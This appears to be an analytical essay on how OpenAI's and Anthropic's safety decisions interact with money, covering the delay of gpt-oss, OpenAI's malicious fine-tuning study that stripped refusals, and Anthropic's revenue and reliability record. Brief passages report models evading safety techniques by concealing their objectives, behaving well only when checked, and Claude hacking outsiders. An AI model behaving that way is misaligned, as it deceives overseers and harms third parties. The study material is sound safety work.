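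The 2025 framework's wording allows this argument. Its list of safeguards calls for such protections whenever OpenAI uses a model with High hacking skills widely inside the company. But its description of the danger refers to models that can also work alone for long periods, which a company in a hurry could read as exempting models that can't.

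## OpenAI's postponed open-weight model, March to August 2025

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, then released it on August 5 as gpt-oss. OpenAI cited safety only for the second delay, which lasted 25 days, although a common account attributes both delays to safety.

OpenAI backed that reason with an unusually detailed study in which its own researchers tried to turn the model into a tool for biological and computer attacks. But the company planned to give the model away, so the delay cost it very little in sales.

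### Two postponements, two reasons

Sam Altman announced on March 31, 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model "in the coming months". The Chinese company DeepSeek had embarrassed American AI firms in January with R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best. After R1's release, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Someone in the field told Fortune (2025) that if OpenAI did not court open-source developers now, it would "lose a lot of influence, goodwill, and community innovation".

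In the announcement, Altman said OpenAI would test the model for safety under its Preparedness Framework, like any other model, and would do "extra work" because people would modify it after release, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025).

On June 10 Altman wrote that the model would come later in the summer, "but not June", because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer. The post did not mention safety. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) pointed out that Altman never explained what the team had done. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's open model is delayed* reported that OpenAI wanted to outperform R1 and other open reasoning models, and Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) suggested that competition was behind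 the delay. From the available evidence, OpenAI appears to have delayed the model to improve it.

By July 10 the press expected a launch the following week. On July 11 Altman confirmed that this had been the plan but postponed the launch, saying "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He did not say how long the tests would take and added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

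OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks after the date it had been planning on in early July. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. OpenAI released GPT-5, the model its paying customers were waiting for, on August 7.

### Why open weights change the calculation

OpenAI can correct a model that runs on its own servers, add a filter that screens questions about viruses, or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every customer at once. It can also ban individual users. It has none of these controls over a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, so a criminal can keep using a faulty version even if OpenAI publishes a corrected one.

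Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because anyone who downloads the model can alter the parameters that the refusals depend on. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on new material. A fairly short round that rewards the model for complying is enough. When OpenAI's researchers tried this on gpt-oss, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer hard science questions as well as before.

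A developer gains more from testing a model before release if the weights will be open. Suppose a model has a flaw that lets people do harm at a rate of h per month. If the company hosts the model, the harm lasts d months, until the company notices and fixes the flaw. With open weights, the model adds to the harm for m months, until something equally useful to criminals is freely available elsewhere, though the harm itself may continue after that. A test that finds the flaw before release therefore prevents harm of h × d for the hosted model and h × m for the open one. If d is one month and m is twelve, the test prevents twelve times as much harm for the open model.

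OpenAI had argued in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 achieved less once others could copy it. In this calculation, that means m shrinks, and it reaches zero if somebody has already published an equally dangerous model. OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible, for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. If every developer reasons this way, each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but together they could move freely available models past a threshold that no single developer would have crossed alone. OpenAI's researchers warned of this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

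A High rating under OpenAI's safety framework would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss, because most of the safeguards that would allow releasing a High-rated model need a server that OpenAI controls.

### Training the model to do harm

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and three OpenAI colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and called this malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers of open models had mostly checked how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how dangerous a modified version could be.

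The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, OpenAI's own method for training reasoning models, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that the framework tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

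For biology, the team first trained the model not to refuse requests. They then trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it material from public and private biology collections. In early experiments, it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into real procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

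The team ran four tests on the fine-tuned model and compared it with human experts, o3 and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
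| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Better than the strong individual, worse than the group | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

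The released version scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Without the refusals, it scored higher than the experts, so the zero was a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. These comparisons probably overstate how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its competitors, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open models.

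The extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, which involve breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned model improved only within the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

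The team also set up five small simulated networks, four of them easy. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of them without help, though the researchers thought a security professional would manage all five. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. By December 2026 this level of ability looked far out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run.

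Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. They argued against a High rating because gpt-oss, even after malicious fine-tuning, was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

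### How well the conclusion holds up

The argument depends on OpenAI's judgment of o3, which was close to the High threshold in biology. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, o3 had beaten the expert score on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used for it, all except ProtocolQA. On July 17, six days after Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI published a system card that treated its new ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model that matches o3 on SecureBio's tests is thus not far below the High threshold, and the argument relies heavily on its weakness at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

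One of the outside reviewers advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test is an imperfect representation of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something no other test did. That reason is sensible, but the decision also kept the one test that o3 had not passed.

METR asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing all the evidence. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on most tests, but not whether OpenAI would have called off the release if the model had scored ten points higher.

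OpenAI consulted three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of them and, by METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the six METR considered urgent. Because of the reviewers' advice, OpenAI added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model can't have seen online.

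The review was limited, however. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the final version, though METR said its conclusions did not change.

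OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says the company asked for a review of its methods, rather than an independent repeat of the experiment, because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large fine-tuning runs. This is a fair point, but without an independent repeat, the main evidence for the safety of gpt-oss comes from the company that wanted to release it.

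In April, the Financial Times had reported complaints that OpenAI fine-tuned only older, weaker models to look for dangerous abilities, and that it tested unfinished versions of its models. For this study, OpenAI fine-tuned the model it was about to publish, which addressed the first complaint. This did not fully address the second, because the researchers used a "near-final" version. They said its abilities were similar to those of the finished model, and OpenAI tested the release version separately for the model card.

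Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a more determined attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not try putting back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. METR added that the study did not cover a richer organization, such as a biology start-up, that retrained the model heavily and then published the result for others to build on.

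OpenAI's filtering roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data. It had little visible effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model without this reduction. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues that also appeared in August 2025, trained smaller models from scratch on thoroughly filtered data and found that they resisted long attempts to teach them the missing biology. The two results are compatible if filtering works only when it is thorough. In that case, OpenAI could have built in a stronger protection, but only by starting before the main training run, months before Altman's postponement in July.

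Later releases reduced the importance of gpt-oss. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap between the best open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's study supports the release of one model in 2025, but can't justify releasing a stronger one without further tests.

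### OpenAI's money in July 2025

OpenAI was losing money but could still raise it easily. CNBC had reported in September 2024 that the company expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. On March 31, 2025, the day Altman announced the open-weight model, OpenAI said it would raise up to $40 billion from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and others. Fortune (2025) noted that the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion, almost double its $157 billion valuation the previous October.

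SoftBank and its partners paid the first $10 billion in April, and up to $30 billion more was due in December. Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* reported that the December payment depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year. SoftBank (2025) said in its annual report that the second payment would otherwise be $10 billion, so OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round* reported a smaller possible loss of $10 billion.

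When Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI had received a quarter of the money and could still lose half of the total. That is considerable financial pressure, but the reported condition concerned the company's legal structure, so launching gpt-oss in July would not have helped to meet it. A scandal over a dangerous model that nobody could withdraw might have hurt its chances, since OpenAI needed regulators to accept the restructuring. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

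OpenAI's payments for computing power were still modest by later standards. In March 2025 it had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion over five years. It had also announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on data centers, though much of that sum was a goal and not yet owed. About $18 billion of the new investment was reportedly meant for Stargate.

The Oracle contract is harder to date. Oracle disclosed on June 30 that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, without naming the customer. On July 22, during the delay, OpenAI and Oracle announced a large expansion of Stargate. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported the $300 billion contract, which covers roughly five years. OpenAI had therefore probably agreed to at least part of the contract before it postponed gpt-oss, but the large payments would not begin for about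 two years. Its contracts with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, and its promise to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, came in October and November.

The delay can't show that OpenAI held back despite pressure from its later financial commitments, because it had not yet made most of them.

### Safety, Kimi K2 or a technical fault?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K2 on July 11. It had about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and was the best open model available "by a clear margin", according to Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. Altman postponed OpenAI's model later that day. Many observers concluded that OpenAI did not want to release a model that would immediately look second-rate.

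The timing suggests that competition from Chinese models may have contributed to the delay, and OpenAI had already delayed once to improve the model. At the end of July, after several more strong Chinese releases, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that OpenAI wanted its model to be "notably better" than those models (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had enough time for some retraining, since the main training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about nine days on 10,000 chips.

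But a few hours is very little time to test a new competitor, decide that one's own model is inadequate and cancel a launch. Someone at OpenAI told Interconnects that the rumor about Kimi was very likely untrue. Goldman reported that OpenAI declined to publish comparisons with Chinese open models when it launched gpt-oss. If OpenAI had spent 25 days trying to beat those models, it either failed or chose not to publicize its success.

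Gizmodo (2025) reported another rumor, from AI developer Yuchen Jin. Jin said that the model was much smaller than Kimi K2 but very powerful, and that OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release". He called the reason absurd but would not reveal it. No published evidence shows whether the issue was a safety problem, an ordinary fault or both.

The strongest evidence for OpenAI's account is the work it did during the delay. SecureBio had finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI had already fine-tuned its own model for harm by July 11. It then tested Kimi K2 on dangerous biology as well, followed by Qwen 3 Thinking, which Alibaba released in late July. OpenAI was therefore still comparing the risks of these models less than two weeks before it published its own. The work also fits the extra testing Altman promised in March, months before Kimi K2 came out.

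This shows that OpenAI used the delay partly as it said it would, but not that safety was the reason for the delay. A company that postponed a launch to fix a fault would probably have used the extra weeks for more safety tests too. Altman also postponed the launch only days before it was due, which suggests either that OpenAI had found something new or that it had set the original date before it knew how long the tests would take. OpenAI has not said which. The changes it credits to the outside reviewers were to the tests and the written reports, not the model.

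Kimi K2, which people blamed for the delay, may also have made it easier for OpenAI to justify ending it. When OpenAI began its study, DeepSeek's model was the main open model for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were strong enough in biology for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available. In terms of the earlier example, their release reduced m.

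### What OpenAI gave up by waiting

Each week of delay may have protected a little of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI offered gpt-oss under a license that lets anyone use it commercially without paying, so other cloud companies could host it and keep the proceeds. It also performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI was selling to developers, so some customers were likely to switch to the free model.

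By delaying, OpenAI risked losing developers who might build their products around a Chinese model and not switch later. Altman wanted them to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described open models as a complement to the company's paid products. This kind of influence may be worth a lot in the long run, but it doesn't provide cash to pay suppliers in the short term.

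OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent for paying subscribers on July 17, while it was still testing the free open-weight model. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and would later judge the open-weight model to be below High. The better explanation for launching the riskier system first is that OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT Agent on its own servers and switch it off, which it couldn't do with an open-weight model after release. A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI moved faster on the product that earned money. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so this comparison can't show whether OpenAI acted out of caution or commercial interest.

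A delay to GPT-5 would have been a better test of how OpenAI acts under financial pressure, but probably still a mild one. CNBC reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion a year, or some $575 million every three weeks. Most subscribers would have kept paying for the older models during a delay, and OpenAI had received $10 billion from investors in April.

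## Anthropic's sales to businesses and the cost of unreliability, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could postpone gpt-oss without losing much revenue because it planned to give the model away. Anthropic charges for nearly everything it releases, so delaying or withholding a model can cost it more. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic has told investors it thinks businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. The leverage thesis assumes instead that safety work delays sales and earns nothing. If buyers do pay for safety and honesty, a company with large bills has a reason to do more safety work.

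### Who pays Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. Many connect their own software to Claude, while others use Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, which writes and tests programs. Annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, has grown very fast.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
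|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion |

The figures up to May come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which draws on Bloomberg, CNBC and Anthropic. The last figure is four times the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) took from an amended prospectus. Actual revenue for each calendar year was much lower, at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). ChatGPT wrote that analysis from the prospectus, so its figures should be read with some caution, although its total for the first half of 2026 matches Fortune's.

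Programming accounts for much of the growth. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called Claude Code the biggest driver of growth. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic put its total annualized revenue at $14 billion. Coding's full share was larger because other companies build programming tools on Claude. Office workers who don't write code bring in far less, averaging under $75 a month each. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, expects growth to slow as the coding boom ends.

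*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. According to the research firm Sacra, the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but none supplied more than 10%. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so Anthropic seems to be growing less dependent on its biggest accounts.

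Anthropic depends more heavily on three cloud companies. Fried reported that nearly half of its first-half revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. All three also invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power and compete with it.

A late model could be expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers move to new models quickly, and they can move to a competitor's almost as easily. A six-month delay would still cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, since many customers would keep using the older model.

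### Availability, accuracy and harmlessness

People use "reliable" for three qualities in an AI service. Availability means the service works when customers need it. Accuracy means its answers are correct and its work does what the customer asked. Harmlessness means the model doesn't injure anyone, either on a user's instructions or on its own.

A filter that blocks questions about viruses makes Claude less likely to help a terrorist, but also less useful to a vaccine researcher. Without such a filter, a model that was always available and always right would be very useful to a terrorist. A customer who pays for a reliable service may be paying only for availability and accuracy.

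### Why a business might pay for dependable behavior

A company is usually responsible for what its software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but a bank could owe far more if its model gave thousands of borrowers bad advice.

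Audits add another cost. A bank or hospital may have to explain to a regulator how it reached a decision, which is harder if its model treats similar cases differently. It also has to repeat its checks when the supplier changes or retires a model. Rijo noted that Anthropic warned investors about both invented answers and retired models.

Before a large company signs a contract, its lawyers and security staff usually want to know where the supplier keeps data, who can read it and what happens after a breach. A supplier with a good record gets through this review more easily. After that, the buyer has a reason to stay, because switching suppliers would require another review.

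Accuracy matters most when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps with nobody watching. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and any mistake spoils the job. Its chance of completing a 100-step job correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance rises to about 90%. Real agents do better than this when they catch their own mistakes, and worse when one mistake leads to others.

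Fewer failures can be worth far more than the price of the tokens. Suppose a job earns the buyer $40 when the agent succeeds and causes $160 of damage when it fails. Turning a failure into a success is worth $200, so raising the success rate from 90% to 95% is worth $10 a job. If the tokens cost $1 a job, the buyer should be willing to pay several times as much for the better model.

For the same reason, Anthropic has a financial motive to test its models for ordinary errors. The motive is especially strong in programming, because programmers run the code and soon find out whether it works.

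### Outages, limits and worse answers

Anthropic's record on availability is mixed. On March 2, 2026, an outage kept thousands of people from using Claude's website and apps. Even a service that works 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month, which is too much for a company that runs its customer service on Claude, though a hobbyist can tolerate it.

Usage limits can also leave paying customers without service. Computing power was scarce, and in August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits for subscribers, saying that some people were running Claude Code around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

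Anthropic can improve availability partly by signing large contracts with suppliers. Nolan reported that it has been renting extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals and helped push it from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Its deal with SpaceX has also grown and could now cost $3.1 billion a month. Improving availability this way increases the fixed payments that critics worry about.

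In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three technical faults had also made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic changed how it spread requests among its servers. The other two faults interfered with how Claude chose its next word, and one of them occasionally put Chinese or Thai characters into English answers.

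Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline in quality. Its privacy rules, which many businesses insist on, also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations users were complaining about. Anthropic denied that it ever lowered quality to cope with demand.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account of problems with Claude Code. In March it had reduced how much the tool reasoned by default because some users found it too slow, and it reversed the change after others complained about the results. It also blamed a bug that made the tool lose track of its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly that had hurt the quality of its code. Anthropic deliberately traded accuracy for speed when it reduced the reasoning, but commercial pressure can favor either one.

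### What customers have rewarded

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what the same group had spent earlier, usually a year before. They would be unlikely to increase their spending that much if they thought Claude was unreliable. But Claude also became much more capable in that time, and businesses were buying more AI in general. Measuring the value of reliability alone would require comparing two models that were otherwise equally good and equally expensive, and the market rarely offers such a pair.

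Failures have hurt sales less than the argument for reliability implies. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, when Claude's answers got worse, and it had reached $9 billion by the end of the year. Some programmers switched to OpenAI's tools, but new customers and higher spending more than made up for their departure.

Anthropic's slow third quarter of 2026 is a better candidate for a case of customers punishing the company, since growth was about a third of the second quarter's 144%. Mowshowitz pointed to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, users' dislike of three successive versions of Claude Opus, and concerns about data retention with Claude Fable. The data concerns would be an example of buyers caring about something other than a model's ability. But Astra's strength is a simpler explanation for much of the slowdown, and it suggests that a late release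 may cost more than a faulty one.

Customers also care a great deal about price. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and the head of another company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5.5 as cutting the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

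However, what a customer pays depends partly on accuracy. A customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts, so a model that succeeds the first time can be cheaper even if each token costs more. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the analyst firm Forrester treats both costs and trust as important to businesses, and expects them to conflict with investors' demands once Anthropic is public.

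The evidence from contracts is also mixed. Kahn reported that Anthropic has encouraged large customers to accept more risk in return for cheaper tokens, by signing multi-year deals that they can't cancel and that have a fixed minimum payment. But since the start of 2024, Anthropic has also promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Claude's output. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had already made similar promises, so developers compete to relieve buyers of at least one legal risk.

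A safety policy can make a supplier look less dependable. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of Claude, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to postpone purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A military contractor might agree with the company's principles and still prefer a supplier on better terms with the government.

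### Dangers that customers don't pay to prevent

A company that uses Claude for its accounts would never notice if Claude also gave a stranger good advice on growing a deadly virus. The company would suffer from an epidemic along with everyone else, but that gives it little reason to pay for prevention. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year to the world, but only $10,000 a year to a company that would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage. The company gets that benefit even if it buys its AI from someone else.

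Customers would also find it hard to detect a loss of control over AI. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline. A customer who sees that a model's code passes its tests can't tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only because it expects someone to check.

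Some work on accuracy reduces these dangers. If Anthropic trains Claude to admit that a test failed, it gets a better programming tool and perhaps a more honest model. Buyers also want agents that don't delete files or leak secrets, and the controls that prevent this may also help against a model that misbehaves deliberately. But customers won't pay for research into a kind of deception that has never harmed them, and a company under financial pressure would be most tempted to postpone that research.

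Misuse can also be profitable. According to Fried, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Revenue for that period was about $33 billion, so their share was $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some experts think much of it comes from distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions to train a copy. Anthropic has a long-term commercial motive to stop copycats, but not to turn away every paying customer whose use is dangerous without threatening its business.

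### The race to the top

Amodei relies on a different mechanism for dangers that buyers ignore. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition leads others to adopt it. Other companies can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can judge risks better if Anthropic shares its analyses. Amodei says "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

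Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. He said only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs among customers, so by his account buyers play a fairly small part in making AI safer.

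Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify accelerating the race in order to spread them, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can have some influence from second place.

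Staying ahead is also expensive. By the time of its amended prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If its influence on safety depends on leading, a delay reduces that influence as well as its revenue, which gives even a conscientious executive another reason to hurry.

### Amodei's list and the replies to it

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The unreleased Claude of 2022 is the best-known early example. Amodei gave more recent examples in October 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticized the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted and discussed the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

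| Choice | Cost to Anthropic | How it may also have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and arguing publicly for more regulation | Political risk at a time when regulating AI was unpopular | The law applies to its largest rivals too |
| Strict safeguards on biology | Legitimate researchers may leave if Claude blocks their questions | Less chance of a ruinous scandal |
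| Refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude | A contract worth up to $200 million, other federal work and some nervous customers | Popularity with consumers and recruits |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Several hundred million dollars of revenue, by Amodei's estimate | Fewer chances for Chinese developers to copy Claude |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Friction with chipmakers | Slower Chinese competitors |
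| Publishing long reports on its models' risks | Staff time and bad headlines | Trust among buyers and recruits |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $48 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | Goodwill |

He also listed the delay of Claude Mythos in spring 2026, the only item about when to release a model. The other items show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money, but they are weak evidence of whether it would cut testing short to meet a deadline. The gift of stock, by far the largest item in dollars, left shareholders with less but did not reduce the cash available to pay suppliers.

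Refusing to sell to Chinese companies was probably a real sacrifice for Anthropic. When it announced the policy in September 2025, its revenue was about $1.4 billion a quarter, so losing $300 million a year would have cut that revenue by roughly 5%. The cost of the Pentagon dispute is harder to estimate. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue that year, but its annualized revenue more than quintupled between the end of 2025 and late May 2026. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, or the publicity might have helped.

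Few customers would pay for the biology safeguards, and some find them a nuisance. Amodei said that Anthropic adopted them after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with biological weapons, and that it had blocked possible attempts at such misuse. Mowshowitz described the safeguards as "crazy aggressive bio filtering". Anthropic has strong reasons to fear a disaster involving its own model, but the disaster may never happen. Blocking harmless questions loses sales immediately, so a company concerned only with short-term revenue would filter less.

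Calvin's list had nine items. Four were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on faster AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two were about Anthropic's rules. The company had weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. It had also written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

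The remaining three concerned politics. In a letter it later walked back, Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place", and had circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws.

Amodei answered that the four items about speed were ordinary business from before he called for a slower pace, and he defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the three political matters better. His defense of flexibility is the weakest part of the reply, because a company facing large bills is most likely to need a fixed rule when it would prefer a flexible one. A promise to stop alone could have cost Anthropic more than most of the items on his list.

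Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's examples had cost Anthropic a lot, and he did not think any of them was a cynical scheme. But he judged the record mixed, and he believed that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of these choices, sometimes in ways the public can't easily see. The forced choices are weaker evidence of restraint, even if they cost a lot.

Anthropic also described itself more modestly to investors than Amodei had to Calvin. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus, filed that same month, played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too.

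## OpenAI's postponed and hurried launches, autumn 2025 to spring 2026

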